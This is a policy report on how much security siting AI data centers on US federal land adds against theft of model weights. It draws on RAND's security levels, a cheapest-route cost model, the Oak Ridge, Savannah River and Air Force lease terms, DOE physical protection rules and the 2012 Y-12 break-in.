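# What siting AI compute on secure government land protects against and what it leaves exposed

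## How model weights are stolen and what raises an attacker's cost

The United States government is opening federal sites to AI data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. A federal site is land the government owns, such as an Energy Department reservation or an Air Force base, whether or not the data center is inside the site's fence. The main attractions are electric power and quick permits, but the government also counts security among the advantages. A thief targeting such a data center would want to copy a set of files called the model weights. How much security a site adds depends on how an attacker would copy those files and whether the site would make that harder.

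### What a thief gains from the weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers keep weights mostly in data centers, although some copies are still on researchers' laptops. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) take up terabytes of storage, and expected that size to grow. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, takes up two terabytes.

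Those terabytes contain most of what the developer paid for. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees have to know, and a skilled thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

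A paying customer of the same model gets far less than someone who steals its weights. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, while the developer can log the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that once the weights are out, malicious users could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain the developer. Nobody can recall openly released weights after people have downloaded them, they note, and a stolen copy is no easier to get back.

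Customers with ordinary access to a model can still copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In July 2026 senior US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of distilling American models, and called it stealing. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that outsiders do not know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, but the copier gets an imitation of uncertain quality and still has to pay to train it.

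The main obstacle to stealing model weights is their size. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. Research ideas are easier to leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique.

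To steal weights, an attacker has to move the data out over a connection or on a storage device, a step called exfiltration. Sending two terabytes over a connection takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second. An outbound limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, slows the transfer and gives the defender longer to notice it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

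### Routes, attackers and security levels

Later work on the subject takes much of its vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, takes its name from the report, for example. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 "attack vectors", techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a technique if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

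| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the vendor does not know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up passwords; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Backdoors in login or encryption products |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes; less secure copies of the weights |
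| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap; side channels; wiretaps |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment or services; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a job candidate |

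An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as radio emission or power draw, that reveals secrets. A supply-chain attack tampers with hardware, software or services before or during their delivery to the target.

The most obvious protection a federal site offers is a guarded perimeter, with fences, sensors, checkpoints and armed response to control who reaches a building. The perimeter is relevant to only a minority of the 38 vectors. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, and one of those seven concerns devices outside the perimeter, such as in an employee's home. Distance from the nearest public road also helps against side channels and some eavesdropping. The perimeter makes little difference to the remaining thirty or so, because the attacker works over a network, through a supplier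 or through someone with a valid badge.

RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 to 5, assuming in most cases that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defenses. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, but their scores for physical access, side channels, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely. They also disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about weak ones. The scores are therefore least reliable for the threats a federal site would help most against.

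RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity into five categories, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop those attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, alongside the physical measures that RAND suggests for each level.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Physical security at the matching SL |
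|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | An ordinary cloud provider's data center |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards; authorized entry only; visitor logs |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | More guarding; a log of all access; no devices near the system |
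| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | Much more guarding; supervision of everyone who enters; routine device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware |

An insider is a person with authorized access who steals or helps others steal. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. OC5 differs from OC4 mostly in the priority a state gives the operation. The most cyber-capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations they care about most, which use expertise years ahead of anything public.

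Guards are a small part of the SL5 benchmark. RAND also asks for a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware, strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. An armed force provides some of the physical measures, but the operator is still responsible for the network, hardware and suppliers at any location.

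Even the full list might not be enough. RAND defines an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Some of its experts believed SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities, built specifically to run trained models, that would meet SL5 with proven technology available today. They would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the design suits national security work and emergency response better than a service for the general public.

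### How well developers protect weights today

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts defense against such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

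As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That is limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew about had never become public. Most AI companies have no duty to report a breach, according to IAPS, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. RAND also counts at least one public leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

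Companies that want better security have had few suitable standards to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concluded that the most widely used security standards were never meant for AI training, and IAPS found no standard specific to AI data centers. NIST, the US standards agency, is starting to fill this gap with draft guidance, SP 800-239. The draft, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, calls for encryption, strict access management and sometimes physical air gaps.

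The choice of site matters partly because a government that decides where a data center goes can also influence its design before construction begins. IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset than to retrofit. Bengio and colleagues expect that coordinated effort could bring some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

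### The claim that federal sites are more secure

In 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy asked companies and others for information about building AI infrastructure on its land. Its request named 16 candidate sites and listed "secure locations" among their potential advantages, along with power infrastructure and collaboration with the department's laboratories. The sites include Pantex, where the government assembles nuclear weapons, and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which studies fusion, so "secure" can hardly mean the same thing at all 16. The department's web page for the request, *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*, emphasizes rapid construction, existing energy infrastructure and fast permits more than security.

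*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes that the federal government help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with faster permits and financing for new power plants, and require security commitments in return. Its best argument is that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it pays for defenses against nation-states and its rivals do not. If those defenses are a condition of getting power and permits, the same spending makes business sense. The protection comes from the agreement, which the government could also make for a data center on private land. Whether it has made such agreements on its own land depends on the terms of the leases.

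A second argument is that companies need help only the state can give. RAND doubted that companies could realize all of SL5 without help from the national security community, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, ties the need for SL5 to a government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, facing a highly capable rival such as China with a project of its own. Again, the government could provide most of this help away from its own land, since an intelligence agency can brief a company's security staff anywhere that has a suitable room.

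The argument for secure government land that does depend on location is protection from physical attack. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), data centers have become more valuable targets for such attacks as federal agencies and infrastructure operators come to rely on AI. Distance and armed guards are a sensible defense against a bomb, which has to reach the building, but model weights can be stolen remotely over a network connection.

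IAPS puts technical defenses first. It considers the most urgent gaps to be those that are specific to AI hardware, require a nation-state to exploit, and span several vendors, so that no single one is responsible. Side channels in AI chips, tampering in the hardware supply chain, and the exfiltration of weights all meet these criteria. IAPS also cautions that government systems are not necessarily secure, since foreign actors frequently breach even high-security ones.

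Both camps see some value in guards and want the government to be involved. They disagree about which weakness an attacker would exploit first, and IAPS has the stronger position because an attacker can choose where to attack.

### The cheapest-route test

RAND observes that different attack vectors can often act as independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If the routes are alternatives, an attacker who knows them will take the cheapest, so a new defense raises the attacker's cost only if it makes that route more expensive.

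Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a remote intrusion costs an attacker 5, recruiting an insider 8, physical entry 10 and a supply-chain attack 20. Moving the data center to a heavily guarded federal site raises the cost of physical entry to 50, but the attacker can still get in remotely for 5. The move raises the attacker's lowest cost only after the operator has closed the two cheaper routes, remote intrusion and insider recruitment.

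| Other defenses | Attacker's cost, physical at 10 | Attacker's cost, physical at 50 | Gain from the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote 5, insider 8, supply chain 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Remote raised to 30 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Remote and insider raised to 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Remote, insider and supply chain raised to 60 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The third row shows a second limit. The site added 40 units to the cost of the physical route, but the attacker's cost rose by only 10 because the supply chain, at 20, became the cheapest route. In general, if P is the old cost of physical entry, P′ the new one and O the cost of the cheapest other route, the site raises the attacker's cost by min(P′, O) − min(P, O). The increase is zero whenever another route already costs no more than P.

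The value of P matters too. Commercial data centers at SL2 and above have guards and visitor logs, so the fair comparison is between a federal site and a guarded commercial building. Comparing the site with an unguarded building would overstate how much protection it adds.

Attacks that need both a remote and a physical step are an exception, because the costs of the two steps add up. For example, an attacker may have to get a device into the building and then operate it remotely. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. If the remote step costs 4 and the physical step costs 6, the attack costs 10. Adding 20 to the cost of either step raises the total to 30.

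A real campaign will typically chain several vectors from different categories, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A route is therefore better thought of as a whole chain of steps, and the attacker chooses the chain with the lowest total cost. A perimeter raises the cost of every chain that includes a physical step but doesn't affect the others. Fences and air gaps belong together because an air gap rules out the chains that run entirely over a network, and many of the remaining chains need someone, or something, inside the building. The same fence adds much less protection around a data center that serves the public over the internet.

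The costs also depend on the attacker. A state can use the same hacking tools many times, and RAND stresses that once it has built its tools and infrastructure, another operation costs far less than developing them did. For an intelligence service with a stock of undisclosed software flaws, hacking in remotely may be the cheapest option, even against a well-defended network. A criminal group without such a stock might do better to bribe an employee.

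## What the leases at Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Air Force bases require

A government that owns the land can refuse to lease it to a company that won't protect its model weights. Since the autumn of 2025, the Energy Department and the Air Force have offered land to private data center companies. Their terms show how far they use that power and whether a tenant's building would be inside the government's fence. At Oak Ridge it would be outside, and the Air Force hopes to move its fences so that its tenants are outside too. At Savannah River, workers would need a badge to enter the site, but no security clearance.

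### The orders behind the offers

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14141*, the first federal order on AI infrastructure, on January 14, 2025. In it, he argued that building AI in the United States would help "prevent adversaries from gaining access to, and using, powerful future systems".

The order lasted six months. Section 4 of President Trump's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) revoked it on July 23, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The new order opens with American dominance in manufacturing and technology, and also mentions national security as one of the things that depend on leading in these industries. Agencies are to support projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (commitments to buy what a project produces), and to speed up their permits, according to *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting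 for Data Centers* from Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

The January order had already been revoked when the Energy Department published its request for proposals at Oak Ridge on September 30, 2025. The Air Force followed on October 15. Any security condition in the order therefore binds a tenant only if the landlord agency wrote it into its own documents. The Oak Ridge request cites four executive orders, on data center permits, AI leadership, advanced reactors and energy, but not the January order.

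### Where the projects stand

On July 24, 2025, one day after the new order, the Energy Department announced that it had picked four of the 16 candidate sites it named in April: the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, Idaho National Laboratory and the former Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky. *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (Nuclear News, 2025) reported that the first three could host both data centers and power generation, which would make the grid more reliable.

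The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the competition for the Savannah River lease. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center (NNSA 2026). Amentum would also build about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. NNSA said the selection was not a final award and that any agreement still had to pass safety and security evaluations. It did not name an AI developer that would use the data center.

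The other sites started on similar schedules. Bidders for Oak Ridge had until December 1, 2025, and bidders for Paducah until January 30, 2026. At Oak Ridge the department hoped to finish negotiating within 90 days. It expected a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build, so even the fastest project would take about a year and a half to open.

The Air Force offered land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains the offer. Private companies will finance, own and run the data centers, each of which should reach at least 100 megawatts. The Air Force wants cash or payment in kind, and first refusal on power from any dedicated plant when the grid fails.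 It neither requires nor promises its own use of the computers.

All these landlords expect mainly commercial tenants. The Energy Department wants Oak Ridge to meet "commercial market needs", and NNSA and the Air Force describe their projects similarly. That makes an air gap harder, because customers have to reach a commercial AI service over a network. A data center that only trained models could be more isolated, but the department accepts proposals for training, serving users, or both.

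### Outside the fence at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) covers about 245 acres in two areas. The department reserves Site Area A, 95 acres immediately west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for AI data centers. It states that this land, which lies outside the laboratory's fence, has "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions." Tennessee Highway 95 runs between Site Area A's two parcels. Some adjacent land, including patrol roads, is a controlled area, so government patrols may pass close to a tenant without any duty to protect it.

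The land also doesn't provide much distance from the public. The larger parcel is 73 acres. If it were square, a building at its center would be about 270 meters from the boundary. That distance would help against someone in a parked car trying to pick up radio emissions, but a developer could get the same distance by buying a private plot of the same size.

Site Area B is even less like a closed government facility. It lies in the middle of an industrial park and includes the footprint of the K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Here too the department reports no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions. A tenant would share internal roads with neighboring owners. A history museum and a visitor center next to the footprint receive visitors every day.

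The demolished plant's footprint, about 83 of the 150 acres, belongs to a national historical park, and current agreements allow only commemoration there, though the parties could amend them. If they did, the department presumes that a data center would have to convey the plant's size to people on the public viewing platform, and so "be constructed to draw attention". Federal land at Oak Ridge evidently includes land beside a tourist attraction, although a large data center can't be hidden anyway and concealment would do little to protect the weights.

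The lease terms do not make up for the missing fence. The department offers the land as it is, without utilities or other government services unless the parties negotiate them. Guards would be one such service, so the forces that protect the department's own nuclear material and secrets do not automatically come with the land. Where the department considers it necessary, the tenant must put up "a fence or boundary demarcation" of a type the department approves, at the tenant's own expense. A boundary demarcation could be much less than a security fence.

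Several other clauses protect the landlord. The tenant may not build or do anything that harms the security of the department's site. The tenant's fence must not stop the department from entering without notice in an emergency, and government staff may also enter at reasonable times for other purposes. Most landlords want such rights, but RAND's SL5 benchmark includes supervision of everyone who enters, so a tenant aiming for SL5 would have to agree with the department on how to escort its inspectors and emergency crews.

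A tenant at either Oak Ridge area would start with the physical security of an ordinary commercial plot. In the cheapest-route test, the cost of physical entry after the move, P′, would therefore equal the old cost, P, and the gain from the site would be zero however well the operator closed the other routes. A tenant could raise P′ by hiring guards and building a strong perimeter, but it could do the same on private land.

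### Moving fences and issuing badges

At Air Force bases, the security requirements for a tenant's staff depend on the parcel's location. In its FAQ, the Department of the Air Force addresses whether construction workers, and later the operators, would have to go through base security every day and undergo background checks. It says it will make every effort to set up a new perimeter ("move the fence") so that the tenant has its own entrance. If the parcel's location makes that impossible, the staff will have to meet the base's security requirements.

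Both sides have reasons to prefer the new perimeter, which puts the data center outside the base's fence before it opens. The tenant's large construction workforce avoids delays at the gate, and the base keeps outsiders away from its aircraft and personnel. But the base's gate would then no longer help protect the model weights. A data center would stay inside only where the shape of the base makes the fence hard to move, regardless of how valuable its models are or how capable the likely thieves are.

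Savannah River comes closest to a data center on a guarded reservation. Sweetspot, a website that tracks government contracts, summarizes NNSA's *Request for Proposals* and the agency's answers to bidders. NNSA offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres and expected to lease about 450 acres for up to 50 years. People working at the tenant's facilities will not need security clearances but will have to follow badging and access rules to enter the site.

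A badge check stops strangers from driving up to the building and records who was on the site and when. It can also keep people without badges farther from the computers than the tenant's plot alone would. But a badge shows only that someone has permission to be on the site, so it doesn't stop a thief who works there. NNSA does not require a clearance, which would add a background investigation.

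Sweetspot's summary is a weak basis for more detailed conclusions. It attributes the same request for proposals to NNSA in one place, to the local electric utility in another and to a state environmental agency in a third. It also mentions NNSA's position on cybersecurity reviews for network connections without stating it. Such reviews would be relevant to the exfiltration of weights only if they covered the tenant's connections to the outside world, because a review of links between the tenant and the site's own network would mainly protect the government.

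How much physical protection Savannah River adds therefore depends on details the lease must settle, such as which tract Amentum gets, who guards it, and how thoroughly incoming vehicles and equipment are checked. Until the parties sign, the badge requirement suggests only that P′ is probably somewhat higher than P, which helps only if every other route already costs more than P.

### A security plan without a minimum

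At Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy requires every bidder to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply chain and other risks. After choosing a tenant, the department expects to refine the plan with it to suit the tenant's work and the site's needs. The department will review security throughout the lease and can order further measures if it finds a new risk. If the tenant cannot reduce a serious risk enough, the department can end the lease.

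These powers go well beyond those of an ordinary landlord, who has no say in how a tenant configures its network. The department could in principle insist on a limit on outbound traffic, independent testing or tighter control over administrators' accounts. It could also tighten the terms years later, as attackers improve. Advocates of special compute zones have this kind of bargain in mind, in which tenants accept security requirements in exchange for land and fast permits.

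The department sets no minimum security level for the plan and names no class of attacker that the plan must withstand. Its requirements for tenants do not mention model weights. It says only that the final plan will rest on "existing standards", but IAPS found no existing standard specific to AI data centers. A plan that satisfied the department might therefore correspond to SL2 or to SL4, and the public documents would not show which.

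The scoring gives bidders little reason to propose strong security. The department ranks proposals on five factors, and the top two, the return to the government (mainly rent) and the bidder's financial capability, together outweigh the other three. The security plan is one of 17 items in the project plan, which is one of the two least important factors. A company that spent heavily on defenses against foreign intelligence services would have less money to offer in rent, and could lose to a bidder with a weaker security plan that offered more.

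The department also considers whether the bidder's team understands the site's security requirements and is willing to comply with them, and it may exclude any proposal that presents an unacceptable risk on any factor, including security. Bidders must therefore meet a minimum standard of security, but they gain little by far exceeding it. That minimum depends on officials whose declared goal in these negotiations is to develop capacity rapidly for the commercial market. NNSA seems to have had similar priorities at Savannah River, where it said when announcing the competition that it would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for permits.

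The plan might not bind the company that owns the model weights, because the tenant need not be an AI developer. The department invites data center operators, energy companies, consortia and other private firms. Amentum's selection at Savannah River shows how a contractor can take the lease and the owner of the weights can arrive later as a customer. The operator can promise good locks, guards and network equipment, but much less about the customer's software, its employees or the copies of the model in its other data centers.

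The department asks bidders to describe who will use the data center, and no tenant may sublet or transfer the lease without the department's written approval. But a customer renting computing power might not count as a subtenant. To protect the weights, the final agreement would have to extend security duties to such customers, and the department has not said that the agreement will do this.

### Keeping foreign rivals out of the ownership

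The Oak Ridge terms are much more specific about foreign influence, and those provisions do address a route to the weights. A hostile state could try to gain access by, for instance, investing in the company that runs the building, appointing a director, or supplying equipment that it can later reach remotely.

The department accepts bids only from companies formed under US law that have majority domestic ownership and control and a physical place of business in the country. It will not consider offers from foreign persons or organizations. A foreign investor could still hold a large minority stake in a bidder, so the department adds further checks.

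One requirement is a ban on any "Entity of Concern", a term from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The term covers companies that the Pentagon has listed as Chinese military companies and those on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations the government considers a risk. It also covers anyone the Energy Secretary identifies as posing an unmanageable threat, either to national security or of theft or loss of U.S. intellectual property.

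The statute mainly stops these entities from receiving the department's money, which would have little effect on a tenant that pays rent. The department closes this gap by requiring bidders to certify that neither they nor any participant in the project is an entity of concern.

Bidders must also disclose their own and each partner's foreign connections and report changes within 15 business days. The department reviews every proposal for undue foreign influence, separately from its technical merits, and continues the review throughout the lease. It can demand that a person or company leave the project. If it cannot reduce a significant risk enough, it can reject the bidder or terminate the lease, and nobody can appeal its decision on the review. If a deal might fall under the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for security risks, the bidder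 must explain how it will approach the committee.

A set of clauses at the end of the request goes further. They would oblige the tenant to give advance notice of new investments, debts and joint ventures involving "foreign countries of concern", the government's term for adversaries such as China. The tenant would have to report every change to its board, with the citizenship of the directors. It would also have to give notice of certain changes in equipment:

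- drones and drone parts from a country of concern, including rebranded ones;
- equipment whose source code someone wrote in such a country;
- equipment from such a country that will connect to the internet or another remote communication system;
- any entity from such a country that will have physical or remote access to the project's equipment after delivery.

The last item is the most relevant to theft, because a maintenance company with remote access already has part of what an attacker needs. But the department calls these clauses only "possible" and may leave some out of the final agreement. The clauses require notice and allow the department to respond, but they don't forbid the equipment outright.

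The ownership rules should make it harder for a hostile state to become a partner or openly act as a supplier. They do less against a front company that conceals its backers, and nothing against a remote intruder or an American employee who takes a bribe. The rules focus on the bidder and its project partners. An AI developer that rents the computers could also have foreign investors, and the department's disclosure rules do not clearly cover such customers.

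According to Sweetspot's summary, NNSA likewise requires majority domestic ownership at Savannah River and reviews bidders for foreign influence. The government could attach the same conditions to a loan or tax incentive for a data center on private land.

### What each agency specifies

The table compares the terms in the Energy Department's Oak Ridge request, Sweetspot's summary for Savannah River and the Air Force's FAQ. "Not stated" means the document leaves the point open, though the agency may have addressed it elsewhere or may still do so in a lease.

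| Site | Fence and entry | Guards | Clearances | Network security | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Site Area A | Outside the laboratory's fence; tenant builds a fence or boundary marker if the department requires it | Not stated; no government services unless negotiated | Not stated | Security plan must cover cyber risks; minimum not stated | Majority US ownership and control; ban on entities of concern; continuing review |
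| Oak Ridge, Site Area B | No access restrictions; shared roads; same rule on the tenant's fence | Not stated; no government services unless negotiated | Not stated | Same as Site Area A | Same as Site Area A |
| Savannah River | Badge needed to enter the site; tenant's own fence not stated | Not stated | Not required | Mentions reviews of network connections; terms not stated | Majority US ownership; review for foreign influence |
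| Five Air Force bases | Fence moved to give the tenant separate access if feasible; otherwise base security applies | Not stated | Not stated; staff must meet base requirements if the fence stays | Not stated | Private owners; limits on foreign ownership not stated |

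## What a guarded perimeter stops, and the 2012 break-in at Y-12

None of these offers puts a tenant under the rules the Energy Department (DOE) uses to guard its own nuclear material. Those rules give federal land its reputation for security and are the most that a guarded perimeter could add to a data center. They were in force at Y-12, a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, when three protesters walked through the perimeter in 2012.

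### How the Energy Department grades its sites

DOE matches protection to the harm that theft or sabotage could do. Its *Physical Protection Program* (2021), an order covering fences, alarms and entry, divides sites into areas with increasingly strict controls. The strictest controls are for special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which DOE sorts into categories from I (the most dangerous quantities and forms) to IV.

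| Area | What it protects | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| General access area | Places open to visitors | Posted rules |
| Property protection area | Employees; buildings and property the government owns or leases | Some means of controlling entry; warning signs |
| Limited area | Classified material; Category III nuclear material; other department assets that need limited access | Permanent barriers; clearance or escort; detection at every entrance; no phones or laptops without approval |
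| Protected area | Category II nuclear material or above | Two fences with sensors and a clear zone between them; searches on entry and exit |
| Material access area | Category I nuclear material | Lies wholly inside a protected area; three separate identity checks; barriers that hold intruders until guards arrive |

From the limited area inward, anyone without an access authorization (the department's term for a security clearance) needs an escort.

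DOE also assigns each asset a protection level, from PL-1 for the most dangerous to PL-8. PL-1 through PL-4 cover nuclear weapons and the nuclear material that could go into them. PL-5 covers national critical infrastructure and sabotage targets that could harm people off the site, and PL-6 covers critical programs and sabotage targets whose effects would stay on the site. PL-7 covers ordinary government property and most classified documents, and PL-8 covers people on department land.

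A tenant's commercial servers would not qualify for any of the higher grades of protection. The order applies to assets under DOE's control, and a private company's model weights are not nuclear material and are not normally classified. The tenant's staff might count as PL-8, but the department can leave PL-8 protection to local police and a commercial alarm company. PL-5 would bring access controls, intrusion monitoring and vehicle barriers, but data centers are not a critical infrastructure sector in their own right, as the American Security Project points out, and the servers would still have to be under DOE's control. Classified work on the servers would require at least a limited area. If the work were unclassified, the department would have to write equivalent protection into the lease.

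The department specifies the attacker that a site must be able to defeat to protect the department's own assets. This specification, DOE's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016), has a secret version and a restricted unclassified version, and neither is public. Hojnacke (2021) told the department's contractors in *Office of Security Policy Update* that a 2020 revision drew on the latest intelligence. Because the specification isn't public, outsiders can't tell how many attackers a site should withstand, or how it compares with RAND's OC4 and OC5. But the sites at least have a defined attacker to defend against, while the Oak Ridge terms don't define one for a tenant.

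Each site with such assets turns the specification into a security plan. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024) requires the site to rank the assets, explain how it will protect each one, and state how many guard positions and which working systems that takes. The guards, called the protective force, are armed. Around the most dangerous material, they work from posts that can withstand high-powered rifle fire, and they must be ready to pursue thieves and recapture stolen material.

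### Delay has to outlast the response

Fences are meant to slow an intruder down while guards are on their way, and they don't hold a determined one for long. DOE therefore requires sites to test detection, assessment, delay and response together. Assessment means finding out what set off an alarm, usually with a camera.

The guards arrive in time if the time the intruder still needs after the first detection (D) is longer than the time the guards need to assess the alarm and reach the intruder in sufficient strength (R). Delay before the first detection does not count toward D.

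Suppose a burglar wants the storage drives from a data center inside a double fence. The times below are only illustrative.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 1 | 11 |
| Cross the clear zone and cut the inner fence | 1 | 10 |
| Reach the building | 1 | 9 |
| Break through the outer door | 4 | 5 |
| Break into the server room and a locked cage | 3 | 2 |
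| Remove the drives | 2 | 0 |

If the guards need 8 minutes and a sensor detects the burglar just inside the outer fence, D is 11 minutes and they arrive with 3 minutes to spare. If they miss that alarm and the next sensor goes off when the outer door gives way, D is only 5 minutes, and the guards arrive 3 minutes after the burglar has taken the drives. The barriers take 12 minutes to get through in both cases. A stronger outer fence would not help in the second case. The site would need more than 3 extra minutes of delay behind the door, or guards who can arrive in under 5.

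Guards who arrive late may still catch a thief who has to carry something out, but they can't undo sabotage or a completed data transfer. Copying two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, so a burglar in a hurry would rather take the drives. If the operator has encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere, the drives alone are useless, and the burglar would have to attack the running chips instead.

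Detection is never certain. DOE requires the sensors around a protected area to detect at least 90% of crossings, and sites must show this every year with 95% confidence. A sensor could meet that standard by detecting 29 out of 29 test intruders. In the example, only the perimeter alarm leaves enough time to stop the burglar, so if the sensors detect 90% of crossings, the chance of stopping him is at most 90%. If the operators also dismissed half the genuine alarms as false, it would drop to at most 45%.

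Operators have reason to doubt alarms. DOE allows each outdoor sensor in such a perimeter one false alarm every 24 hours. A perimeter with 100 sensors could therefore produce a false alarm about every 14 minutes and still comply, and animals and bad weather would set off more alarms.

### How three protesters reached the uranium building

Y-12 had long been known as one of the most secure facilities in the United States, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Early on July 28, 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters reached the outside wall of the building where Y-12 stores highly enriched uranium. One of them was an 82-year-old nun, according to the watchdog group POGO's article *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. A month later, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National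 Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

The protesters cut through three fences before any guard saw them. Security staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer at a post beside the point of entry checked the area with a camera that can turn and zoom. Site rules allowed such cameras for this purpose only when locked in position, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing. The camera showed the protesters breaking through, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or the gun port.

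At the wall, the three hung banners, spray-painted messages and pounded on the building with a hammer, according to the Times Free Press' *Inspector issues scathing report on Y-12*. Guards inside thought the noise was maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often arrived in the dark without warning, although plant officials said there was an approval process that involved the guards' own employer.

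According to POGO, a single guard arrived about 20 minutes later. He told the investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered". He spent some time on the phone with a supervisor, did not draw his weapon, and let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually secured the scene, and the site went into lockdown.

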